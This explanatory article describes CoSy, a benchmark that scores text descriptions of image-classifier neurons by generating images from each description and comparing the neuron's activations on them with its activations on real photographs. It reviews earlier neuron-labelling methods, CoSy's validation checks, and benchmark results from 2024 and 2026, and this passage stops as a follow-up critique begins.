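# CoSy: testing text descriptions of vision neurons with generated images

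## How neurons were given descriptions, and how these were checked, before 2024

CoSy, short for Concept Synthesis, tests short text descriptions, such as "polka dots", of what single neurons in image-recognition networks detect. It generates images from a description and measures whether the neuron responds to them more than to ordinary photographs. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *CoSy* because each existing method for producing such descriptions had its own standard of success, which made the methods hard to compare.

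An image classifier takes a picture's pixels and returns a score for each of a fixed list of categories. It computes these scores through layers of simple units called neurons, each of which turns outputs of the previous layer into a new output. A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given image. In a convolutional layer, a neuron (a "channel") applies the same small filter at every position of the picture and so produces a map of values, which CoSy and some of the methods below average to one number per image. Training ties each last-layer neuron to one class, such as "coffee mug", so its meaning is known. Hidden neurons, in the earlier layers, have no such label. Training adjusts them in whatever way improves the final scores, so researchers have to study a hidden neuron's behaviour to work out what it detects.

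What a neuron can detect depends on the images its network was trained on. Most networks in this literature were trained on either ImageNet or Places365. ImageNet has 1.2 million images of objects in 1,000 classes, including many dog breeds. Places365 has 1.6 million images of scenes in 365 categories, such as kitchen, living room and coast.

Looking through pictures by hand works for a few neurons, but the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, has 2,048 of them. Text descriptions let researchers search for neurons by keyword, though the results depend on how good the descriptions are. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, searched the descriptions of neurons in several classifiers for words like "face" and "nose" and then inspected the hits. They found 213 face-selective neurons in networks trained on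 ordinary ImageNet and 142 in networks trained on a version with blurred faces, so the blurring had not kept the networks from learning to detect faces. In another experiment, they trained a classifier on pictures that often had the class name written in a corner, then tested it on pictures with random names. Its accuracy was 58.8%, and deleting 13 neurons whose descriptions mentioned text raised that by 4.9 percentage points.

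### From labelled regions to free text

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) made the first attempt to describe neurons automatically. They assembled Broden, a set of images in which annotators had marked objects, parts, materials and other concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. For each neuron, they found the value that only 0.5% of all positions in its activation maps exceed. They then enlarged the maps to image size and kept the positions above that value, which gave a mask of where the neuron responds strongly. They scored each concept by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the mask and the concept's annotation divided by the area covered by either, with both areas summed over the dataset. The highest-scoring concept became the neuron's label if its score passed 0.04.

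To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 image patches per neuron and asked whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, against 91% of labels people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The method can only name concepts that are in Broden, and adding a concept means marking it in many images by hand. Each of the four methods that CoSy later compared is meant to avoid some of these limitations.

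MILAN, the method of Hernandez and colleagues, writes free text. It takes the 15 images that activate a neuron most and masks out everything except the regions where the activation is high. A captioning model then proposes descriptions of what the regions have in common. To train it, the researchers showed such sets of regions for about 20,000 neurons from seven networks to three people each. A second model estimates how likely people are to use a given text for any neuron at all. MILAN keeps 50 candidate texts and picks the one with the highest value of

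log p(text | regions) − λ log p(text), with λ = 0.2.

The subtraction works against phrases that would fit any neuron. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the captioner gives "similar patterns" a probability of 0.10 and "polka dots" 0.08, while their probabilities for an arbitrary neuron are 0.05 and 0.0005. "Similar patterns" then scores about −1.70 and "polka dots" about −1.01, so "polka dots" is chosen even though the captioner gave it the lower probability.

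*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) describes neurons without human annotations by using CLIP, a pair of networks, one for images and one for text. CLIP was trained on a very large number of captioned pictures to give each picture and its caption nearby vectors, so the dot product of two vectors measures how similar an image is to a text. CLIP-Dissect computes this similarity between every image in a probing set and every word in a vocabulary, usually the 20,000 most common English words. It also records the neuron's average activation on each image, and returns the word whose similarities across the images best match those activations.

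CLIP-Dissect's accuracy depends heavily on how it measures the match between a neuron and a description. It gave only 15.9% of a ResNet-50's output neurons their correct class name when it used cosine similarity over all images, but 95% when it used SoftWPMI. SoftWPMI resembles MILAN's formula, with CLIP supplying the probabilities, and in practice it uses only the 100 most activating images. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that cosine similarity fails because it gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the neuron.

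*Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) presents FALCON, which also relies on CLIP. FALCON crops the highly activating images to the part that drives the neuron and uses CLIP to find the five closest captions for each crop in LAION-400m, a large collection of captions from the web. It then scores each word in those captions by how closely the captions containing it fit the crops. For one neuron, the highest-scoring words were "white", "dog", "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded". Next, FALCON finds images that resemble the first group in the rest of the network's representation but activate this neuron weakly, and removes any word that also describes them. This removed "white" and "dog", and the remaining words described the komondor, a dog with a corded coat, fairly well. The procedure needs more than ten strongly activating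 images, and only about 20% of the neurons in the layers studied had that many.

The last of the four, INVERT, goes back to a fixed list of labels but does not use pixel masks. In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) treat each neuron as a detector and ask which labelled concept it detects best. They measure this with the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If every image that shows the concept is paired with every image that does not, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the image showing the concept activates the neuron more. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. The AUC also comes with a significance test, which Bykov and colleagues wanted because the small overlaps in Network Dissection's results might be accidental.

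INVERT can join labels with AND, OR and NOT. It described one neuron in ResNet-18, a smaller classifier, as "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", with an AUC of 0.96. When the researchers required a description that covered more images, the AUC fell to 0.82. INVERT's descriptions also depend on the list of labels available. It first labelled another neuron in the same layer "African chameleon". After Bykov and colleagues added 50 pictures overlaid with Chinese characters and a label for them, the description changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99.

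These methods could describe the same neuron differently. Suppose a hidden neuron in an ImageNet classifier responds to dark spots on a light background, and its most activating images are mostly Dalmatians, with a few spotted dresses. MILAN, which works from masked regions, might return "black spots", or "similar patterns" if its captioner performs poorly. CLIP-Dissect compares whole images with single words and could well return "dalmatian"; Oikarinen and Weng report a real neuron that was labeled "zebra" although it probably detects stripes. FALCON would find plain white dogs among the weakly activating images, remove "white" and "dog", and keep "spotted" and "dalmatian". INVERT would give "dalmatian" if restricted to one ImageNet class, and perhaps "dalmatian OR leopard OR ladybug" if allowed three terms. Each description fits the top images, but they imply different responses to a spotted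 dress.

### Four papers, four yardsticks

Hernandez and colleagues compared MILAN's descriptions with human annotations of the same regions using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. On networks left out of training, MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38, and Network Dissection scored between 0.21 and 0.25. They called this a sanity check rather than direct evidence that the descriptions are reliable, and warned that the descriptions are partial and possibly noisy.

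FALCON tested its descriptions in a crowdsourced study. Participants saw the strongly and weakly activating images for 115 neurons and chose the set of words that best described the first group and not the second. They picked FALCON's words 86.4% of the time, MILAN's 13.5% and Network Dissection's 0.1%. The margin is hard to interpret because FALCON's elimination step is designed to meet this same criterion, while MILAN never uses the weakly activating images.

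Output neurons allow a firmer test because the correct description of each is its class name. On ResNet-50, Oikarinen and Weng used a sentence-embedding model to measure the similarity between each description and the class name. CLIP-Dissect scored 0.53, Network Dissection 0.30 and MILAN 0.28. Bykov and colleagues counted exact matches on three ImageNet classifiers. INVERT described between 73% and 87% of the output neurons correctly and Network Dissection about 19%, though Network Dissection was limited to masks derived from bounding boxes.

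None of these comparisons tested CLIP-Dissect, FALCON and INVERT on the same neurons. Extending the output-neuron test to all three would have given only weak evidence of how accurately they describe neurons in earlier layers. Training makes each output neuron represent one nameable class, which is the easiest case for any labelling method, especially one whose vocabulary contains the class names. A hidden neuron may respond to a texture, to two unrelated things, or to something for which English has no word, and there is no known correct description to check a method's answer against.

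For hidden neurons, the papers relied instead on human judgement, which proved to be a coarse measure. Oikarinen and Weng asked crowd workers to rate CLIP-Dissect's descriptions from 1 to 5 against each neuron's ten most activating images. The descriptions averaged 3.57, less than a point above the 2.61 for words drawn at random from the vocabulary.

The images themselves are a deeper problem. Kopf and colleagues object that people who judge a description against the most activating images are judging only how well it fits those images, which are the extreme tail of the neuron's activations. Oikarinen and Weng had already sampled pictures from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of a neuron's activations. The descriptions usually fitted the first group, but the other two contained quite different things, only loosely related to the text. Descriptions of colour neurons fitted better across these groups.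 The mismatch is partly due to class size. Each class has 50 of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, or 0.1%, so even for a perfect detector of one class, nine tenths of the top 1% must be images of something else. But class size doesn't determine what those other images show or how strongly they activate the neuron, and a description drawn from 15 or 100 pictures contains no information about either.

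INVERT uses every image, but its measure is also less sensitive when a concept is rare. Suppose a neuron is activated most by the 50 leopard images, then by the 50 Dalmatian images, then by everything else. The leopards are only 50 of the 49,950 images that the Dalmatians are compared with, so the AUC for "dalmatian" is still 0.999.

### Tests with made-to-order inputs

If a description is accurate, new inputs that fit it should activate the neuron. Testing this requires examples that match the description, which generative models could produce by 2023. *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) used this approach in SASC, a method for explaining any component that turns a text into a number. A language model first summarises the three-word phrases that activate the component most and proposes five explanations. For each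 explanation, it then writes 20 sentences, half related to the explanation and half not. The explanation's score is the difference between the component's mean responses to the two halves, divided by the standard deviation of its responses to ordinary text.

Singh and colleagues tested the scoring itself on 54 artificial components they had built with known answers. SASC recovered 88% of the answers, against 75% without the scoring step. With heavy noise added to the responses, the gap widened to 68% against 46%. Explanations with higher scores were also more often right. These results are decent evidence that generated inputs can separate good explanations from bad ones. The comparison with human-written explanations of components inside BERT, an older language model, is weaker evidence. SASC's explanations scored higher 61% of the time, but SASC selects its explanations by that same score.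 The researchers also say that the method describes only the inputs with the largest responses, a limitation the vision methods already had.

Among methods for images, the most similar to CoSy is MAIA, an agent built around the vision-language model GPT-4V. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues introduced it in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024). Some of them had worked on MILAN, and on MIT CSAIL's project page, also titled *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, they describe learned labellers of that kind as tools for "one-shot hypothesis generation" that cover a limited set of inputs and are often imprecise. Given a question about a neuron, MAIA works in rounds. It can retrieve the photographs that activate the neuron most, generate new images from a prompt or edit existing ones, measure the activations, and use the results to plan the next experiment. It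 might generate images of a Dalmatian and a spotted dress to see which the neuron responds to. On artificial neurons with known descriptions and on several trained networks, its descriptions were comparable to those of human experts.

Later papers still build on MAIA. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) adapts its interface and keeps the image generator among its tools, and *AnyBottle* (2026) uses MAIA to label visual concepts, with a limit of 25 rounds for each. But MAIA generates images to write its own descriptions. It chooses different experiments for every neuron, so the activations it records can't be used to compare a description from MILAN with one from INVERT on a common scale.

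## How CoSy scores a description, and the checks its authors ran

CoSy runs the same experiment on every description, whichever method produced it. Laura Kopf and five colleagues, based in Berlin and Potsdam, posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in May 2024 and published it that December at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Kopf, Marina Höhne and Kirill Bykov had also worked on INVERT, so they were testing their own method alongside its competitors.

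CoSy assumes that a good description is understandable to people and names an input that strongly activates the neuron. Activation is easy to check for "coffee mug", because ImageNet contains labelled photographs of coffee mugs. It is much harder to check for MILAN's free text or CLIP-Dissect's large vocabulary, because no labelled collection covers all the descriptions they can produce. A text-to-image model can generate example pictures from almost any written phrase.

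The assumption covers only images that fit the description, so for a neuron that responds to both polka dots and fire engines, either phrase alone would count as a good description.

### The three steps

To test a description, CoSy first inserts it into a prompt, normally "realistic photo of a close up of [concept]", and generates 50 images with Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), an openly available text-to-image model.

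Next, CoSy runs these synthetic images and a set of control images through the network and records the neuron's activation on each. The control images are the validation photographs from the dataset the network was trained on. ImageNet has 50,000 of them.

CoSy averages a channel's map of values, so the size of an object in the picture affects the neuron's activation. Suppose a neuron with a 7 × 7 map outputs 10 wherever there is a dog's face and 0 elsewhere. Its activation is 0.4 if the face covers two of the 49 positions and 4.1 if it covers 20, so close-ups will tend to produce higher activations than distant views of the same object. CoSy needs only these activations from the network, so it works for both convolutional networks and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

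In the last step, CoSy compares the two sets of activations. Let A₀ be the n activations on control images and A₁ the m activations on synthetic images. Kopf and colleagues use two scores:

AUC = (number of pairs with a < b) / (n × m), where a comes from A₀ and b from A₁;

MAD = (mean of A₁ − mean of A₀) / (standard deviation of A₀).

The AUC is the same measure as INVERT's, except that synthetic images replace the labelled images of the concept. Fifty synthetic images and 50,000 control images give 2.5 million pairs to compare. The Mean Activation Difference (MAD) is the neuron's average activation on the synthetic images minus its average on the control images, divided by how much its activation normally varies. MAD has no upper limit, and an unrelated description should score about 0 on average.

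Suppose a neuron's activations are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on five control images and 4.5, 6 and 7 on three synthetic images. The synthetic image has the higher activation in 14 of the 15 synthetic-control pairs (all except 4.5 against 5), so the AUC is 14/15, or 0.93. The synthetic mean is 5.83, the control mean is 3 and the control standard deviation is 1.58, which gives a MAD of (5.83 − 3)/1.58 = 1.79.

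If the 7 were a 70, the AUC would still be 0.93, because it depends only on the order of the activations, but MAD would jump to 15.1. A single image with an extreme activation therefore can't produce a high AUC. The drawback is that the AUC can stop rising when a description fits well. Synthetic activations of 6, 7 and 8 give an AUC of 1, and doubling them to 12, 14 and 16 leaves it at 1, while MAD rises from 2.5 to 7.0. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) report in *LINE* that the AUC often reaches this ceiling, and they chose a different score to guide their labelling method.

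In the May 2024 version, MAD was the difference between the two means, which depends on the scale of each network's activations. The published version divides this difference by the standard deviation to correct for scale. Correct class names averaged 15.95 in ResNet18 and 7.55 in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, in the May version. In the published version, which also tested more neurons, the averages were about 6.5 and 13.1, so ViT-B/16 scored higher instead of ResNet18.

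### Prompts, generators and real photographs

A CoSy score means little unless the generated images show what the description names. To check this, Kopf and colleagues drew 50 classes from ImageNet and 50 from Places365, and generated 50 images per class with each combination of two text-to-image models (SDXL and Stable Cascade) and five prompts. They used CLIP to measure how similar the generated images were to real photographs of the same class, with 1 as the maximum.

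On ImageNet, the close-up prompt did best, with a similarity of 0.72, and "a painting of [concept]" did worst, with 0.64. On Places365, "photo of [concept]" did best, presumably because a close-up of a kitchen may show little more than a tap. The researchers therefore used that prompt for networks trained on scenes. The exact wording seems to matter less than asking for a photograph. With SDXL, the three prompts containing the word "photo" scored between 0.62 and 0.64 on Places365, a small range compared with the standard deviation of about 0.09, while the painting prompt scored 0.57.

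The two generators produced about equally realistic images, but SDXL's were more varied. When the researchers compared the images of an ImageNet class with one another, the close-up prompt gave an average similarity of 0.89 for SDXL and 0.94 for Stable Cascade. Some variety is desirable, since real objects vary and 50 near-copies test little more than one image would. The researchers used SDXL for the remaining experiments. With SDXL, the close-up prompt gave more realistic but less varied images than "photo of [concept]", which had a similarity of 0.84.

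Kopf and colleagues found no sign that broad descriptions produce more varied images than narrow ones, though one would expect them to. They started from "ladybug" and "pug" and moved up through WordNet, a database that arranges words from specific to general, until they reached "entity". At each level they generated 50 images and measured how similar these were to one another. They suspect that the generator's settings affect this similarity more than how general the word is. The test was small, with only two starting words, but its result is a problem for broad descriptions because 50 images of "animal" may cover only a small part of what the word means.

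Images that CLIP rates as realistic could still affect other networks in unusual ways, for instance because of artefacts that people don't notice. The researchers therefore compared how output neurons respond to real and synthetic images of their own class in four ImageNet classifiers: ResNet18, DenseNet161, GoogLeNet and ViT-B/16. The synthetic images activated the neurons slightly more on average. For the "coffee mug" neuron in ResNet18, the two sets of activations overlapped heavily.

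Kopf and colleagues consider the difference small because zero lies within one standard deviation of it. This criterion is lenient because the standard deviation measures how much the classes differ from each other, and a consistent upward shift could easily be smaller than that. A plausible cause of such a shift is that the generator draws cleaner and more typical mugs than people photograph. If the shift is similar for all descriptions, it has little effect on comparisons between labelling methods, but it inflates each individual score somewhat.

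### Correct names against random ones

The most important check tested whether CoSy gives high scores to correct descriptions and low scores to wrong ones. For 50 output neurons in each of the four networks, Kopf and colleagues scored each neuron's class name and the name of another class chosen at random. The correct names had average AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99, and the random names had average AUCs of 0.44 to 0.49. The average MAD was between 6.5 and 13.1 for correct names and about 0 for random ones.

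These averages leave little doubt that CoSy can tell a correct class name from an unrelated one. Scores for single neurons are harder to interpret, particularly the AUC. In GoogLeNet, random names had an average AUC of 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.23, so a fair number of them probably scored above 0.7. This is probably because 50 pictures of the same thing tend to get similar activations. If a "coffee mug" neuron responds weakly to anything round, 50 pictures of some other round object may all outrank most of the control images. MAD separates correct names from random ones better. In the same network, it averaged 7.74 for correct names (standard deviation 2.14) and −0.06 for random names (standard deviation 0.78). An AUC of 0.75 with a MAD below 1 is therefore weak evidence for a description.

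The control set contains real photographs of each neuron's own class, which also activate it strongly. When the researchers removed them, the AUCs of the correct names stayed between 0.98 and 0.99. Little change was possible, because removing 50 of 50,000 control images can move an AUC by at most about 0.001. MAD rose from 7.74 to 8.01 in GoogLeNet and from 13.12 to 14.7 in ViT-B/16, roughly as expected, since a few very high activations inflate the control set's standard deviation. The test used only single classes, and the effect on the AUC would be larger for a description like "dog", which fits thousands of ImageNet's validation images.

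Text-to-image models start from random noise, so each run produces different pictures. To see how much this affects the scores, Kopf and colleagues generated images for six ResNet18 output classes with ten random seeds each. The mean AUC was 0.998. The lowest class average was 0.992, for "beer bottle", with a standard deviation of 0.004 across seeds. However, all six descriptions were correct and scored close to the maximum, where a different set of pictures can't change the AUC much. The experiment didn't test descriptions with lower scores, such as an AUC of 0.7, which have far more room to vary.

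Generating the images is slow. With three Tesla V100 graphics cards, the researchers needed about 12 minutes to produce 50 images for each of three prompts, or four minutes per description. At that rate, testing one method's descriptions for 50 neurons takes a little over three hours. Doing the same for all 2,048 neurons in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 would take almost six days, unless many neurons shared a description.

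### Near misses and concepts that are hard to draw

Every check with a known answer used output neurons, whose class names are mostly concrete things that an image generator can draw. CoSy is meant for hidden neurons, but the experiments give no direct evidence of how well it scores descriptions of them.

The wrong descriptions were also easy to reject, because a randomly chosen class usually has nothing to do with the neuron. Labelling methods tend to make subtler mistakes. For the spot-detecting neuron imagined earlier, SDXL would draw dark spots for both "black spots" and "dalmatian", and both could score highly. A harder test would have compared "coffee mug" with "cup", "espresso" and "kitchenware" on the "coffee mug" neuron, and checked whether the correct name scored highest. Kopf and colleagues did not run such a test, although comparing good labelling methods requires ranking plausible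 descriptions. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, later found that neither AUC nor MAD reliably penalises descriptions that are too narrow.

Kopf and colleagues note that the generator's training data may lack a concept, and the resulting poor pictures can give a correct description a low score. They suggest examining that training data or using a more specialised generator. The problem would matter a good deal in medicine, where they hope to apply CoSy, because a general-purpose generator may have been trained on few medical scans.

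The other limit concerns abstract descriptions such as "white objects". Given that prompt, a generator might produce 50 pictures of white vases, while the neuron responds to snow and wedding dresses. The researchers argue that such difficulties partly reflect the quality of the description, which people should be able to understand without effort. That is fair for a vague phrase like "similar patterns", but "white objects" is clear, and some neurons may well detect them. If that description gets a low score, someone has to look at the 50 images to find out whether the description was wrong or the images represented it poorly.

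## What CoSy found about MILAN, CLIP-Dissect, INVERT and FALCON

Kopf and colleagues first used CoSy to compare MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT on six networks. ResNet18, ResNet50, ViT-B/16 and DINO ViT-S/8 (a vision transformer that learned without class labels) were trained on ImageNet. DenseNet161 and a second ResNet50 were trained on Places365. The researchers randomly chose 50 neurons from the second-to-last layer of each network, and each method described them using 50,000 of the network's training images. INVERT could give each neuron only one label, not a combination. CLIP-Dissect chose from the 20,000 most common English words plus the dataset's class names.

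The table gives the average AUC followed by the average MAD.

| Network (training set) | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (ImageNet) | 0.61 / 0.69 | 0.93 / 3.85 | 0.93 / 3.23 |
| ResNet50 (ImageNet) | 0.44 / −0.08 | 0.95 / 4.98 | 0.96 / 4.62 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.78 / 1.29 | 0.89 / 1.67 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 (ImageNet) | 0.59 / 0.37 | 0.95 / 4.59 | 0.73 / 2.70 |
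| DenseNet161 (Places365) | 0.56 / 0.44 | 0.82 / 2.52 | 0.85 / 2.21 |
| ResNet50 (Places365) | 0.65 / 1.11 | 0.92 / 3.73 | 0.94 / 3.54 |

MILAN came last on every network by a wide margin. On the ImageNet ResNet50, its descriptions did no better than random class names had done on output neurons. It did better on the Places365 ResNet50, but still far worse than the other two methods.

CLIP-Dissect and INVERT are much closer to each other. INVERT has the higher AUC on four networks, but on three of those it leads by only 0.01 to 0.03, little more than the choice of 50 neurons could produce by chance. The AUCs differ clearly only on the two transformers, where INVERT leads by 0.11 on ViT-B/16 and CLIP-Dissect leads by 0.22 on DINO ViT-S/8. INVERT may do worse on DINO because it can only use the dataset's labels, and DINO never learned to tell those classes apart. INVERT's AUCs also vary more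 on this network than on any other (standard deviation 0.27), so its labels probably suited some neurons well and others hardly at all.

Even the better methods have much lower MADs on hidden neurons than correct class names had on output neurons. The gap is especially wide for ViT-B/16, where correct names had their highest average MAD but INVERT's descriptions reached only 1.67. The descriptions may be only partly right, or hidden neurons may be less selective than output neurons, and the benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations.

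### Why MILAN scored so low

MILAN often produced phrases such as "white areas", "nothing" and "similar patterns". Kopf and colleagues think its scores were low largely because such phrases are hard for a text-to-image model to draw. If so, the scores reflect SDXL's limits as well as MILAN's.

The researchers reply that a description should be understandable, which is convincing for "nothing" and "similar patterns", since these would fail almost any test. "White areas" is clearer and could be correct. MILAN's captioning model was trained on descriptions from people who saw only the strongly activating regions of each image, and white may have been all that those regions had in common. SDXL may then generate images where the white is on an object that the neuron barely responds to.

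CoSy can, however, give a colour description a high score. When Zaigrajew and colleagues ran it on a ResNet50 trained on Places365, CLIP-Dissect's description of one neuron as "green" got an AUC of 0.94. This is a single case, but it means we can't assume the image generator is the cause when a colour description scores low.

Other evidence against MILAN's descriptions doesn't depend on generated images. Oikarinen and Weng had found that, for output neurons, MILAN's descriptions were much further from the class names than CLIP-Dissect's. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024), which presents a competing labelling method, reports that MILAN described 168 of 512 neurons in the image network of a CLIP model as "text". For many of them, the newer method found the specific word that activated the neuron, or a subject that the text had to be about, such as video games. "Text" is easy to understand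 and fairly easy to draw, but it is too general to tell these neurons apart.

Two other explanations for MILAN's low scores fit the results less well. *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* (2024) points out that a text generator trained on MILAN's annotations for one type of network, such as a ResNet, performs differently on another, such as a vision transformer. If this were the main problem, MILAN should have done worst on the transformers, but its lowest score was on a ResNet. The second possible explanation is that MILAN uses activation maps to find the relevant part of an image, and most of the layers in the benchmark output only one number per image. But MILAN also scored near chance in the convolutional layers of ResNet18, which do have maps.

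Poor descriptions probably account for much of MILAN's deficit. The share is uncertain because phrases like "white areas" may have received lower scores than they deserved. Scoring only the descriptions that SDXL can draw well would help settle this.

### Earlier layers and FALCON

Kopf and colleagues next compared layers 1 to 4 and the output layer of the ImageNet ResNet18, again with 50 random neurons per layer, and added FALCON to the methods tested. All four methods generally scored higher in later layers, more clearly in MAD than in AUC. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT had high AUCs in every layer, while MILAN and FALCON stayed around 0.5.

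Kopf and colleagues conclude that descriptions of neurons in earlier layers are less accurate. In examples from layer 2, feature visualisations, which are images optimised to activate a neuron, showed that the neurons detect simple patterns, but the methods mostly named more complex things. INVERT's labels were names of objects and animals, so it could hardly describe simple patterns. The researchers add that such patterns may be hard to put into words at all.

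A lower MAD doesn't necessarily mean that a description is worse, though. Early neurons often detect things that occur in almost every photograph. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron for horizontal edges has an average activation of 5 on the control images, with a standard deviation of 2. If pictures of horizontal lines raise the average to 7, the correct description has a MAD of only 1. A later neuron that responds to dogs might average 0.2 on the control images, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 3 on pictures of dogs, for a MAD of 5.6. Both descriptions are correct, but the second has a higher MAD because dogs are rarer in photographs than horizontal edges.

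The high AUCs in early layers are also weaker evidence than they seem. If a neuron detects green, close-ups of broccoli will activate it more than most photographs do, and "broccoli" will get a high AUC. Someone relying on that description would wrongly conclude that the network recognises broccoli in one of its first layers.

FALCON's result needs more caution because Kopf and colleagues had to change its settings. FALCON normally describes a neuron only if more than ten images activate it strongly and the captions it finds match the images closely enough (a CLIP similarity above 0.8). With these filters, it could describe only 7 neurons in layer 2, 5 in layer 3 and 15 in layer 4. That was too few for a random sample of 50, so the researchers set both thresholds to zero. As a result, the main comparison includes many neurons that FALCON's filters would normally exclude. *LLM-assisted Concept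 Discovery* handled the same problem by evaluating FALCON separately.

Kopf and colleagues also compared all four methods on the 27 neurons that passed FALCON's filters. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT again had high MADs in all three layers, and FALCON and MILAN had lower ones. The changed settings therefore don't fully explain FALCON's poor result, although 5 to 15 neurons per layer are too few to measure the gap well.

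Zaigrajew and colleagues suspect cropping is the cause. They argue that FALCON's crops are often misleading or hard to interpret, which makes its descriptions too broad. MILAN also works from parts of images, while CLIP-Dissect and INVERT use whole images. CoSy uses whole images too, which may explain some of the gap between the two pairs of methods.

In the paper's examples, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT gave neuron 221 the same description, which scored high on both measures. All four methods gave very different descriptions of neuron 260, and images generated from FALCON's and MILAN's descriptions activated it about as much as ordinary photographs did.

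### CLIP-Dissect against INVERT, and a second run

INVERT may have an advantage on the AUC because it chooses its labels by the same measure, as Kopf and colleagues acknowledge. On MAD, which neither method optimises, CLIP-Dissect leads on five of the six networks, including all four convolutional ones. Most of these leads are small relative to the variation between neurons, but the results give little reason to rank INVERT first overall. Kopf and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on INVERT, deserve credit for also reporting MAD, on which INVERT usually came second.

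The choice of vocabulary is another problem. Zaigrajew and colleagues noticed that the 2024 benchmark had added class names to the methods' default vocabularies, which they say improved the scores. This is plausible, at least for CLIP-Dissect, because neurons in the second-to-last layer feed directly into the class scores. A class name will therefore often describe them fairly well, and most class names are easy to draw. The list of common English words contains many that neither describe these neurons well nor are easy to draw. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found that, on an ImageNet ResNet50, CLIP-Dissect tends towards abstract words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic".

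INVERT already chooses from dataset labels, so adding them to CLIP-Dissect's list made the comparison between those two methods more even, but MILAN got no similar help. The added labels also make CLIP-Dissect's scores a poor guide to how well it would do on a network whose training classes are unknown.

In 2026, Zaigrajew and colleagues ran CLIP-Dissect and INVERT through CoSy again, as baselines for their own labelling method, LINE. They used 100 neurons per network and each method's default vocabulary: the 20,000 common words for CLIP-Dissect and ImageNet's class names for INVERT, even on networks trained on Places365. Four networks appear in both studies, with these average AUCs:

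| Network (training set) | CLIP-Dissect, 2024 | CLIP-Dissect, 2026 | INVERT, 2024 | INVERT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (ImageNet) | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| ResNet50 (ImageNet) | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| ResNet50 (Places365) | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

Every score fell, but vocabulary can't fully explain the drop. On the three ImageNet networks, INVERT's scores fell at least as much as CLIP-Dissect's, even though INVERT could still use the class names and CLIP-Dissect no longer could. On the Places365 network, the vocabulary probably did hurt INVERT, which had to describe a scene classifier with names of objects and animals. INVERT labelled the neuron that CLIP-Dissect had called "green" as "butterfly", with an AUC of 0.81.

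The two studies also tested different neurons. For the ImageNet ResNet50, the sampling error of each average is about 0.01 to 0.02, so the choice of neurons could explain some of the 0.08 drop, but probably not all of it. The synthetic images also differed. CoSy's code doesn't reset the image generator's random seed between descriptions, and Zaigrajew and colleagues warn that processing the descriptions in a different order changes both the images and the scores. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

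The second run covered six networks, including DINOv3, a newer relative of DINO, and a ResNet18 trained on Places365. Across all six, CLIP-Dissect averaged an AUC of 0.84 and INVERT 0.82. Both scored 0.76 on DINOv3, so CLIP-Dissect did not repeat its large lead on the older DINO network. The order on MAD was more stable. CLIP-Dissect again led on every convolutional network, and INVERT again led narrowly on ViT-B/16. The overall MAD averages were 2.74 for CLIP-Dissect and 1.81 for INVERT.

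INVERT scored higher when Zaigrajew and colleagues let it combine three labels instead of using only one. They wrote the logical operators as ordinary words in the image prompt. INVERT's overall AUC rose from 0.82 to 0.88, above CLIP-Dissect's 0.84, and its MAD rose to 2.25, still below CLIP-Dissect's. The ranking of the two methods therefore depends on the score, the network and the settings.

The averages also hide large differences on single neurons. For neuron 1277 in the second-to-last layer of the ImageNet ResNet50, CLIP-Dissect's "fountains" had an AUC of 0.99 and INVERT's "pot" only 0.52. LINE called this neuron "geyser", which also scored 0.99, so it probably responds to jets of water or steam. For another neuron in the same network, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT both returned "turtle", which scored 1.00. A third neuron seems to respond to birds. INVERT called it "bird of prey" (0.99),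 and CLIP-Dissect called it "juvenile", which scored 0.95 even though few readers would guess from it what the neuron detects.

The second run also covered earlier layers, with up to 100 neurons in each. LINE was the only method whose average AUC stayed above 0.8 in every layer of the five networks tested. Kopf and colleagues found high AUCs for CLIP-Dissect and INVERT in the early layers of ResNet18, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the second run, because both methods were already below 0.8 in the late layer of ViT-B/16. Zaigrajew and colleagues add that a vocabulary of colours and textures might describe early neurons better than ImageNet's class names, which LINE also starts from.

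## What a high CoSy score does and does not show: tests of 2025 and 2026

CoSy's AUC and MAD both come from comparing synthetic images with control images, so the two scores can agree even if that comparison is flawed. In 2025, Oikarinen and colleagues tested the scores themselves for such flaws. Two of the three researchers had created CLIP-Dissect, which did well on CoSy, so they weren't defending a method that had scored poorly.

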